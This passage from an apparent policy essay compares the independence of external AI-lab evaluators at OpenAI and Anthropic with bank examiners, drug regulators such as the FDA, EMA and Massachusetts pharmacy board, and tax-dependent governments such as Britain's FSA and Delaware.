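- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and chooses its own priorities within that run.
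- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the scheme as a whole but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says its own access is not "employee-like".

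Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on assessors talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

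Those limits make it harder to hear candidly from employees, which is the main benefit of being on site. An engineer who thinks a safety test is a formality is unlikely to say so once the company has joined the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Mowshowitz quotes a term that lets Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

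### How the evaluators differ from bank examiners

| | Resident OCC examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The OCC | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's staff |
| Who pays? | The OCC, out of fees from banks | METR, out of donations | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
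| Who can redact or delay findings? | The OCC decides what to publish, and examination reports stay secret | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Who can end the access? | The OCC, but not the bank | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Do findings have legal force? | Yes | No | No |

AI evaluators compare well with bank supervisors on financial independence. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, whereas METR relies on donations, although labs have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. Losing one lab's cooperation would therefore not bankrupt it, whereas the Office of Thrift Supervision was more financially vulnerable to losing Washington Mutual.

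METR's evaluators have less power than resident bank examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any of METR's authority at will, and that METR has too few staff. The point about authority is right, since the arrangement is voluntary, but the point about staffing is weaker. In 2012, JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees, or one resident OCC examiner for every 4,000. Six evaluators would match that ratio at a company of 24,000 people, which is almost certainly larger than Anthropic.

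A lab's power to end access could affect evaluators even if no one makes a threat. Goldman's examiners feared losing voluntary disclosures even though they had legal authority. METR's staff have no such authority, and they know that a lab they offend could remove them. But METR publishes its findings under its own name, which bank examiners can't do, and a lab that removed its evaluators would attract a good deal of attention. Publicity is METR's only sanction, so any redaction weakens it.

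Anthropic has used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the removal and describe the gaps in general terms. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but a lab could cite it to remove almost anything about how its research works. The redactions left METR's unflattering conclusion intact.

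OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Apollo argued for working inside the firm on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release, so the ban on Transluce covers the results that working inside was meant to provide.

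### Which safeguards from banking are there?

OpenAI's short pilots serve the same purpose as rotation, since six weeks is not long enough for an assessor to become too familiar with middle management, though it is also too short to learn which managers to distrust. Amodei offered METR ongoing access, and neither side appears to have limited how long one evaluator may stay. METR's evaluators may also become familiar with lab employees outside the office. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Rotating evaluators between labs would do little about friendships within the same small community.

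AI labs have at least some cooling-off rules for evaluators. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cool-off periods and conflict disclosures, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A private agreement binds only those who sign it, while the one-year cooling-off rule for bank examiners is federal law.

Off-site review is the weakest of the three. A resident examiner's full findings go back to an agency whose other staff can question them, and at smaller banks, state and federal examiners alternate, which adds a second opinion. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the organisation under review. California's scheme for licensed verifiers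 is one attempt to give such assessors a public mandate.

Elected politicians have already tried and failed to see more. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

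## How have local and industry-funded drug regulators performed?

A bad batch of medicine can kill people a thousand miles from the laboratory that made it, and an AI model could do its worst damage just as far from the lab. When a small bank fails, by contrast, many of the people it hurts live nearby and vote for the politicians who oversee its state examiners. Medicine also offers a longer test of industry funding, because drug companies in the United States and Europe have paid much of the cost of regulators' reviews of their products for over thirty years.

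### A Massachusetts pharmacy with patients in other states

A compounding pharmacy mixes a drug for a particular patient, such as someone allergic to a dye in the ordinary version. American states license and inspect these pharmacies, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacturers. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, got a state pharmacy licence in 1998. It later operated more like a manufacturer, sending large batches of injections to clinics around the country.

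In 2012 NECC shipped more than 17,000 doses of a steroid for spinal injections from three lots contaminated with fungus. The CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives a final count of 753 cases in 20 states and 64 deaths. Michigan had 264 of the cases, Tennessee had 153, and Massachusetts had none. Federal prosecutors later put the deaths at more than 100, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Director of Operations for New England Compounding Center Sentenced*.

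The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Pharmacy had known of problems at NECC since 1999. *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012), by House Energy and Commerce Committee staff, reports that the board investigated at least twelve complaints before the outbreak. Regulators, pharmacists or doctors in Idaho, Nevada, Texas, South Dakota, Iowa and Wisconsin had written to complain, mostly about how NECC sold its drugs. The board often only sent the firm a private letter, which did not count as discipline.

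The more serious warning came in 2002, when two patients at a hospital in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid. The FDA found bacteria in nearly a third of the vials it tested from the hospital. In February 2003 federal and state officials met to decide who should deal with NECC. They agreed that it was a compounder rather than a manufacturer, which left the matter to the state. The FDA's investigators recommended halting production until the firm could show that it made its drugs reliably, and going to court if Massachusetts would not act.

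Massachusetts nearly imposed a public penalty on NECC. In September 2004 the state's pharmacy board voted for a public censure and three years' probation, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012). NECC's lawyer asked for a private penalty, warning that a public one would lead other states to open investigations and that the costs would be "devastating". The board refused. Lawyers at the state health department then appear to have negotiated for more than a year, and in January 2006 the board approved much weaker terms. NECC had to let an outside evaluator inspect it twice. The probation was private and suspended, and the board did not report the agreement to the national association of state pharmacy boards.

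On its first visit, the evaluator found, among many other problems, that NECC had no rule requiring staff to wash their hands before mixing drugs. In an April report, it judged the firm largely compliant. Six days later, a jury convicted the evaluator's chief executive and chief compliance officer of fraud, in a case that had begun three years earlier. Senate staff could not establish who had chosen the evaluator. The board closed the matter in June, and a month later it licensed a far larger drug company with the same owners.

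In July 2012 Colorado's pharmacy board sent Massachusetts photographic evidence that NECC was shipping drugs without prescriptions for named patients. The Massachusetts board's director took no action, and the state later fired him. The complaint had arrived before NECC shipped the last of the three contaminated lots, according to the Associated Press report *Mass. Pharmacy Board Director Fired*.

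Some of this looks like capture. NECC asked for a weaker penalty and got one. Its manager sat on a state committee that was revising the rules for compounding pharmacies. In 2004 a pharmacist who appears to have worked for NECC joined the eleven-member board, though she took no part in its decision on the censure. But Senate staff found no explanation for why the health department's lawyers gave way, and blamed inertia. Claims Journal (2012) reports that the state's health commissioner, less than three weeks into the job, told Congress she was determined to find out why.

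The secrecy of the 2006 settlement matters as much as its leniency. NECC feared regulators in other states, whose residents were receiving its injections, and Massachusetts agreed to terms that kept the settlement secret from those regulators. A board that answered to voters in Michigan and Tennessee would have had little reason to accept those terms.

The federal regulator did not do much better. The FDA's investigators were also close to NECC, in the agency's New England office, but the FDA left the decision to the state. After inspecting NECC again in September 2004, the FDA took more than two years to send a warning letter and almost two more to answer the firm's reply. It then did nothing until the outbreak. In 2011 its staff received a copy of an order Colorado had issued against NECC and apparently did not pass it on to Massachusetts. That year the agency also suspended inspections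 of compounding pharmacies because its lawyers doubted its authority, according to a House Republican report covered by Fox News.

Those doubts had a basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* explains that the Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits in the federal law on compounding in 2002, and that appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest of the law survived. Both regulators had detected the problem years in advance, but each could assume the other was responsible for acting.

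### What changed after the outbreak

Congress settled the argument over authority in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. The act removed the unconstitutional provisions so that the FDA could enforce the rest, as Gottlieb (2018), then the agency's commissioner, told a House committee. It also created a new kind of firm, the outsourcing facility, which may ship sterile drugs in bulk without a prescription for each patient but must register with the FDA, meet federal manufacturing standards and accept FDA inspections.

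Registration is voluntary, and the law firm Akin Gump counted only 73 registered facilities after five years, although the FDA had expected hundreds more. Pharmacies that don't register may not legally sell in bulk, but enforcing that rule requires inspections. By January 2018 the FDA had inspected compounders more than 400 times and sent over 150 warning letters.

Another federal rule addresses the problem of out-of-state patients. A pharmacy may send no more than 5% of its prescriptions across state lines unless its home state has signed an agreement with the FDA to investigate complaints from other states. Pharmacies would therefore lose customers if their home state ignored outsiders' complaints. This is a good idea that could be adapted to AI, but the FDA's agreement with the states was still a draft in January 2018.

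Massachusetts also passed a law in 2014 that reorganised its pharmacy board, strengthened the board's power to impose fines and created specialty licences, according to the law-firm summary *Important Compounding Pharmacy Law Empowers Board of Registration in Pharmacy* (2014). So a host government can learn, though Massachusetts did so after 64 deaths and a national scandal. Federal prosecutors in Boston brought charges against NECC's staff. Michigan, which had the most deaths, was the only state to prosecute anyone over them, according to Michigan Public (2024).

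### Changchun Changsheng and the officials of Jilin

China's drug regulators also work at several levels. The national agency approves medicines and can inspect any factory, while provincial agencies handle much of the routine supervision. In July 2018 national inspectors made a surprise visit to Changchun Changsheng, a vaccine maker in the capital of Jilin province, and found that it had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine.

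It had also sold substandard doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, most of which went to children. On 18 July the provincial regulator fined the company 3.4 million yuan for about 250,000 of these doses. The company had made 566 million yuan in net profit the year before, according to Chemistry World's *Fifteen arrests amid evidence of bribery related to vaccines*, so the fine was about two days' profit.

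Parents' anger then spread on social media, and the State Council, China's cabinet, sent its own investigators. They found another 247,200 substandard doses, which nearly doubled the total. Caixin Global (2018) noted that the government did not explain how provincial inspectors had missed them or whether local officials had tried to hide them. In October the same provincial regulator fined the company 7.2 billion yuan over the rabies vaccine, about 2,000 times the first fine. The two fines are not directly comparable because the rabies case was a different and larger offence, but Beijing had also become involved between them.

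The Communist Party's leadership concluded that local government and supervision departments had neglected their duties, according to the National Health Commission's *Officials punished for vaccine scandal* (2018). It held more than 40 officials accountable, seven of them at provincial level. Jilin's vice-governor, the mayor of Changchun and a former head of the provincial drug agency lost their posts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top officials sacked over China's vaccine scandal*.

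These findings are a political verdict and contain little about motives. China Daily reported that Jilin's party chief spoke of problems in some officials' "work style". Court papers showed that the company had bribed the head of one local disease control centre, but he bought vaccines and did not supervise the factory. National leaders also have an interest in blaming the provinces, though they did punish some people in Beijing, including the party secretary of the national market regulator, and put a former deputy head of the national drug agency under investigation. The firmest evidence of local leniency is therefore the first fine and the undercount.

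China's response differed from America's. In *China's Vaccine Scandal 2018* (Chen and Lai, 2018), Chen and Lai judged that a merger of several national agencies in March 2018 had little effect on relations between Beijing and the provinces. The 2019 vaccine law brought supervisors closer to the factories but left them answerable to the province. Article 71 requires provincial drug regulators to assign inspectors to vaccine makers (*Vaccine Administration Law of the People's Republic of China*, China Daily, 2019). The inspectors check manufacturing, collect evidence of illegal conduct and report to the provincial regulator.

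These inspectors resemble the resident examiners at large American banks, but they answer to a government with a stake in the local economy. They may have been used partly because there were few alternatives. In 2019 an official said the national agency had no more than 100 vaccine inspectors, which he called "completely inadequate" (Beijing Review, 2019).

### When the same inspector keeps coming back

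The boards in Massachusetts and Jilin answered to local governments. FDA inspectors answer to the federal government wherever they live, so their record on return visits offers some evidence about the effects of familiarity without local politics. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device factories and 2,863 device recalls over seven years.

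If inspectors judge well, the factories they mark down should go on to have more recalls. This pattern was strong on an inspector's first visit to a factory but much weaker when the same inspector returned. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that the risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspector had concluded. After an inspector's third visit, the risk was 57% higher, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. That figure is based on few cases, because only 285 inspections (6%) were third or later visits by the same person.

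The researchers estimated that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fall of 20%, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). This assumes that inspectors' familiarity with a factory causes the extra recalls. The FDA does not assign inspectors at random, and it may tend to send the same person back to factories that already have problems. Still, that would not easily explain why inspectors' reports became less accurate. Shah, one of the researchers, linked the problem to the FDA's efforts to work more collaboratively with manufacturers.

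This fits the banking evidence better than it first appears to, because the benefit of having a bank supervisor nearby did not seem to come from long acquaintance. An office close to the firms could rotate its inspectors without losing that benefit. But with only a handful of frontier labs, inspectors would soon return to labs they had already inspected.

### How drug companies came to pay for their own reviews

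Some bank supervisors are funded by fees, but drug regulators have taken industry funding further. In the United States, the FDA began charging drug companies fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, had complained for years that the FDA took too long to approve drugs, and the agency lacked the staff to go faster. Companies accepted the fees because the money would pay for more reviewers and the agency would commit to target dates for its decisions.

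The FDA's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was $6.8 billion, including $3.6 billion (53%) from user fees. That total also covers food and tobacco. For human drugs alone, industry has lately paid around two-thirds of the FDA's costs. Industry's share is higher in Europe. Maryanne Demasi's *From FDA to MHRA*, a 2022 investigation in the *BMJ*, put it at 86% for the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and 89% for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the whole European Union.

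The simplest worry is that a regulator will approve drugs to earn more money, but the American system limits this. The law determines how much the FDA's prescription drug fees should raise each year. The agency then sets its rates so that 20% comes from applications and 80% from annual charges on drugs already on sale, according to a 2025 Federal Register notice. Approving one more drug therefore does not earn the agency extra money. Congress also decides each year how much tax money the FDA gets and how much it may collect in fees (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

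Industry gets its influence when the fee programme comes up for renewal. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates the terms with companies before Congress votes. Few regulated industries have such a regular chance to discuss their regulator's budget and deadlines with it. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, during the current round, industry representatives questioned why payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. In August 2026 the agency published the performance goals it proposes to accept for 2028 to 2032.

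Fees also pull money towards the work that companies want. At first the FDA could spend them only on reviewing new drugs, and until 2002 it could not use them to monitor drugs already on sale. Congress set minimum levels of tax funding so that fees would not replace taxes. But in 2025 FDA employees feared that the House's budget would force them to cut other work to meet the minimum for reviews, according to Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

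### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited the volume on capture with Moss, has done the best-known research on this. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), which he wrote with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that once the FDA had target dates, its approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. The paper then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

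The drugs approved close to the deadline had more safety problems later. The odds that their makers would withdraw them for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain. The plausible range for the first runs from 1.3 to 27.8, because companies withdraw few drugs. FDA staff also disputed the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

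Difficult drugs take longer to review, so decisions on them would cluster near a deadline even if nobody rushed. This probably explains part of the gap. But if the FDA is short of time on these drugs, a fixed deadline is most likely to hurt the decisions that need the most thought.

Other evidence is more favourable to the fees. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) also found no significant change in withdrawals. But withdrawals are a crude measure of safety, since a drug can do harm for years without being withdrawn. *The risk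 we bear* (Olson, 2008) used reports of serious side effects instead, and found more of them for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster.

Delay also harms patients. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, it counted about 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, though this leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Even so, the benefits of faster review appear to have been larger than the harm, and I would not treat the FDA's experience as proof that industry money ruins a regulator.

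The effects of the fees are also hard to separate from those of the deadlines. Congress could have paid for the extra reviewers out of taxes without promising deadlines, or set deadlines without charging fees. The companies' money mattered because they paid it in exchange for faster reviews. Labs that paid for their own regulator would have strong reason to ask for the same bargain, though a late model doesn't deprive a dying patient of treatment the way a late drug can.

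### European agencies that compete for work

A company that wants to sell a drug in America needs the FDA's approval, but in Europe it has often been able to choose its regulator. Under the mutual recognition system, a company asks one country's agency to assess a drug, and other member states are then expected to accept that agency's decision unless they see a serious risk to public health. The assessing agency earns the fee.

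For *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), the sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis interviewed regulators and companies. They found that national agencies competed for applications, largely on speed, and had come to treat companies as customers. An agency known for being slow or asking awkward questions risked losing applications to other agencies, along with the income that paid its scientists. Companies could therefore threaten to switch regulators without relocating, much as Countrywide switched bank supervisors.

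There is strong evidence of the incentive and of a growing emphasis on speed. The evidence that patients were harmed is weaker, because other countries could still object to a decision and a quicker agency may simply be better organised. Companies also have less choice of regulator now, because many new medicines, including those for cancer, must go through the EMA, where a committee appoints the national experts who lead the assessment.

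In *The Influence of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2005), the House of Commons Health Committee criticised the UK drug regulator, the MHRA, for not examining companies' data closely enough and for weak monitoring of drugs after approval. It thought the agency was too close to the industry, citing shared policy aims, frequent contact and the exchange of staff. The MHRA was funded entirely by fees from the companies it regulated and, unlike many regulators, competed with foreign agencies for that income. The committee feared that this could distract it from public health.

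The committee relied on testimony and case histories and did not compare the MHRA with a similar tax-funded agency. Still, it identified a risk that American evidence can't be used to study, because the FDA has no rivals. If Congress made one state's approval of an AI model valid in every state, and states charged for the assessment, they would face the same temptation as Europe's drug agencies.

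### Moving a regulator from London to Amsterdam

The EMA moved from London to Amsterdam in March 2019, after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The move is a rare test of whether a regulator's expertise depends on its location, because the agency kept the same powers, fees and EU oversight.

The European Medicines Agency had about 900 staff when Brexit forced it to leave London. In a 2017 survey, their willingness to move varied greatly between the cities competing to host the agency, and fewer than 30% would have gone to some of them. Amsterdam was one of the popular choices, yet by August 2018 the agency expected to lose about 30% of its staff. It cut back on work it considered less urgent, including guidelines and international cooperation, and stopped publishing companies' clinical trial data. Publication restarted for Covid-19 products in 2020 and more widely only in 2023.

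The EMA's main work continued through its move from London. It recommended 84 medicines for approval in 2018, 66 in 2019 and 97 in 2020. The move may have contributed to the 2019 dip, but the totals also depend on how many applications companies submit. In December 2020, less than two years after leaving London, the agency recommended its first Covid-19 vaccine.

The EMA recovered from its move out of London partly because scientists at national agencies across Europe assess the drugs, while its own staff organise and support their work. Before Brexit took effect, the agency transferred responsibility for more than 370 medicines from British assessors to those in other countries. An agency with all its experts in one office would have fared worse, as the savings bank supervisor did when it moved to Dallas and lost most of its examiners. An AI regulator would probably resemble the savings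 bank supervisor more than the EMA, since few governments have a team that can assess frontier models.

When Britain left the EU, it kept its universities, its drug companies and the assessors at its medicines regulator, the MHRA, but the MHRA lost its European work and the fees for it. The MHRA could still move fast, and on 2 December 2020 it became the first regulator in the West to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine. But in 2021 it planned to cut about a fifth of its staff, and by 2023 it had a backlog of clinical trial applications, which it cleared that autumn. Since January 2024 it has let companies use approvals by the EMA, the FDA and several other foreign regulators to get a quicker decision in Britain.

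## What does relying on an industry's taxes do to a government's rules?

Taxes affect a regulator less directly than the fees drug companies pay to the agencies that review their products. Firms pay taxes to the treasury, and the politicians who spend the money decide what the rules are, who enforces them and on what budget. So even an inspector who never thinks about tax revenue may be following instructions written with revenue in mind.

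Britain before 2008, Delaware and Ireland each got a large share of their revenue from an industry whose rules they wrote or enforced. For each, it helps to ask how much the industry paid, which rule was at stake, whether firms threatened to leave, what the government did, and what else could explain its actions. The last question matters most because none of the three has a comparison group like the banks whose supervisors stayed nearby.

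### London before the financial crisis

Financial firms paid roughly a quarter of Britain's corporation tax in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Including the income tax of their well-paid staff, they probably supplied more than a tenth of all British tax.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised most of Britain's financial industry. Firms' fees funded it, but firms had no other British regulator to switch to. The whole style of supervision was at stake, more than any single rule. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 set the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public understanding, consumer protection and less financial crime. The FSA also had to consider the value of keeping Britain competitive in finance. That was only one factor to weigh, but it gave any firm that disliked a proposal a legal argument against it.

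Ministers also pushed for lighter regulation. In 2005 Tony Blair, then prime minister, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as a great obstacle to efficient business. Later that year his finance minister, Gordon Brown, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The United States had tightened its accounting laws in 2002, foreign companies were listing their shares in London instead of New York, and ministers wanted that to continue. Neither man was responding to a particular bank's threat to leave.

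Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, was the first to fail. It raised most of its money from other financial firms instead of savers, and it could not replace that money when lending markets froze in August 2007. Savers queued to withdraw their deposits in September, and the government nationalised the bank the next February. In a review published in March 2008, the FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weak points of its business model, that senior FSA staff had not checked the supervisors' work, and that the team was too small and changed too often.

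The tax explanation doesn't fit Northern Rock well. The bank was a regional lender that could not plausibly have moved to New York, and it paid a small part of the industry's taxes. Its supervisors seem to have neglected it rather than favoured it, though their agency would have found it hard to justify hiring more supervisors when ministers wanted light regulation.

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) fits better because it was one of the world's largest banks. In 2007 it led the takeover of most of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and a year later the British government had to rescue RBS, eventually putting in about £45 billion. At the time of the takeover, the FSA had about six people supervising RBS, whereas JPMorgan had about 65 resident examiners in 2012.

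The Financial Services Authority's (FSA's) *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) blamed the bank's managers and board first. It also blamed deficient global rules on capital and liquidity, and admitted that the FSA had not challenged the bank enough, according to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*. According to MoneyWeek's *FSA sees mix of factors behind the failure of RBS*, the FSA admitted that it had concentrated too much on how banks treated customers, that its supervision of major banks' soundness was "inadequate", and that it had worked from mistaken assumptions about financial stability "against a backdrop of political pressures" for light regulation.

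Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, also told members of Parliament that the political pressure was real and that giving in to it had been a mistake, according to *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*. An agency under attack has reason to blame the government, but Turner had less to defend than his predecessors because he had not run the FSA before the crisis. Parliament's Treasury Committee did not accept the pressure as an excuse. In *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*, the committee called the findings a serious indictment of the FSA's leaders, whatever the assumptions and political pressures of the time.

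Turner's main explanation for the crisis had little to do with tax. The Financial Services Authority's *The Turner Review* (2009), written at the government's request, traced the crisis largely to global trends, including rising leverage and a misplaced reliance on sophisticated mathematics. Turner said the crisis had challenged the theory of rational and self-correcting markets on which regulators had built their approach, according to The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes 'The Turner Review'* (2009). Regulators in Washington and Frankfurt believed much the same, and American, German, Dutch and Belgian taxpayers all rescued banks. Germany depended far less on finance than Britain did, so supervisors can fail without heavy reliance on an industry's taxes.

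Tax revenue from banks may still have made it more comfortable to believe that markets correct themselves. A finance ministry that collects billions from banks plausibly has little reason to fund research into whether that belief is true, but no official has described deciding against such research for that reason.

London is also weak evidence against having supervisors near the firms they oversee, because the FSA's failures didn't come from spending too much time with bankers. Northern Rock and RBS had their headquarters in Newcastle and Edinburgh, hundreds of miles from the FSA in Canary Wharf. HSBC and Barclays, a few minutes' walk from the FSA, got through the crisis without state capital. Four banks are too few to show whether distance mattered, and HSBC had a huge base of Asian deposits to draw on.

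After the crisis, Parliament split the FSA's work between new bodies from 2013 and dropped the duty to consider competitiveness. It brought competitiveness back in 2023 as a secondary objective for both main regulators. Banks had also learned to threaten openly to leave. In April 2015 HSBC began a formal review of whether to move its headquarters out of Britain, partly because of a special tax on banks' balance sheets. In July the government announced that it would cut that tax in stages and eventually stop charging it on foreign business, and in February 2016 HSBC decided to stay. Alongside the cut, the government added a surcharge on bank profits, which shifted the tax burden from HSBC towards domestic lenders rather than lifting it from the whole industry.

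### Delaware and the companies that register there

Delaware depends on revenue from companies that have little presence there. An American company chooses a state in which to incorporate, and that state's law governs disputes between its managers and shareholders wherever they live. Nearly two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware, as have OpenAI and Anthropic, but very few have their main offices there. Delaware therefore shows how depending on companies for revenue affects a government's rules when few of those companies are based there.

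Delaware collected $1,826 million in fiscal year 2025 from its franchise tax on corporations and a similar tax on partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs), according to DEFAC (2026), the council that forecasts the state's revenue. DEFAC expects about $2.1 billion for 2026, including related fees. The State of Delaware's *Financial Overview* projects a General Fund, the state's main budget, of about $6.9 billion, so registered companies supply around 31% of it. Delaware has roughly 400,000 households, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Part 2 of the Delaware Civics 101 Series* (2026), so the companies contribute more than $5,000 per household.

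In January 2024 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Within weeks Musk moved the incorporation of his rocket company, SpaceX, to Texas, and in June Tesla's shareholders voted to move Tesla's there too. Dropbox and a few others chose Nevada. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that Meta was considering a move. Leaving Delaware is easy, since a company needs its shareholders' approval and some paperwork but doesn't have to relocate its employees.

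Delaware legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 17 February 2025, and the governor signed it five weeks later. It concerns controlling stockholders, who own enough of a company to direct it and can use that power to sell it their own assets at a high price. Delaware's courts had held that such a deal escapes a strict test of fairness only if both the independent directors and the other shareholders approve it. SB 21 requires only one of these approvals for most deals, but still requires both for a deal that takes the company private. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that directors and controlling stockholders who meet the conditions are safe from damages and from orders to undo the deal.

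Unusually, the motive for SB 21 is on record. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the law in court for the state, writes that legislators passed it amid concern that companies would move elsewhere, and that state officials and business supporters stressed protecting the franchise revenue.

A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the law soon after it passed. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he was suing over a $117 million purchase of assets from Clearway's controlling stockholder, and he argued that SB 21 took power away from the Court of Chancery and wiped out claims shareholders already had. SB 21 applies to past deals unless a case was already pending by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026, deciding that the legislature had the power to pass it but not whether it was a good idea.

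Legislators could have had good legal reasons too. In a 2024 case about Match Group, the dating company, Delaware's highest court confirmed that the strict test covered every kind of deal with a controlling stockholder, not just buyouts. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes SB 21 as an effort to restore predictability after rulings like that one. Most of the published commentary comes from law firms that advise companies, so it leans towards this view, but the courts had extended a demanding standard. A legislature with no franchise revenue might also have narrowed that standard, though it would probably have taken longer than five weeks.

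*Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, also links recent Delaware Supreme Court rulings, including one in December 2025 that restored Musk's pay, to worry about companies leaving. That ruling is harder to attribute to the state's reliance on revenue from companies, because appeal judges often overrule lower courts for ordinary legal reasons and don't write the state's budget.

Delaware's legislators were surprisingly afraid of losing companies, given how little each one pays. The state charges no corporation more than $250,000 a year in franchise tax. When Tesla left, Delaware lost less than 0.004% of its General Fund. About 270 companies paying the maximum would have to leave for the loss to reach 1%. No single firm has leverage over the state, so legislators must have feared that a few famous departures would prompt many others.

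New Jersey was the favourite state for companies to incorporate in until 1913. That year its governor, Woodrow Wilson, got strict laws against monopolies passed, and companies moved to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the laws within a few years, but the companies did not come back.

There is little sign now of a rush to leave. The state gained 24,000 corporations and more than 130,000 LLCs and partnerships in 2025, according to WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers for the first time*. But corporate franchise revenue rose by only about 1%, and officials forecast no growth for the next two years. In May 2026 the state raised its annual tax on LLCs and partnerships from $300 to $400, according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware policy group. So Delaware eased the law for large corporations and raised taxes on small entities, which have less reason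 to care about corporate law. It is unclear whether SB 21 prevented an exodus or whether most companies would have stayed without it.

Legal scholars have argued about this since 1974, when William Cary, a former head of the federal securities regulator, wrote that US states were in a "race for the bottom", competing for companies' fees by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies whose state protected shareholders poorly, so managers would have reason to incorporate in a state with good law. If Winter is right, relying on an industry's money can lead a government to write better rules.

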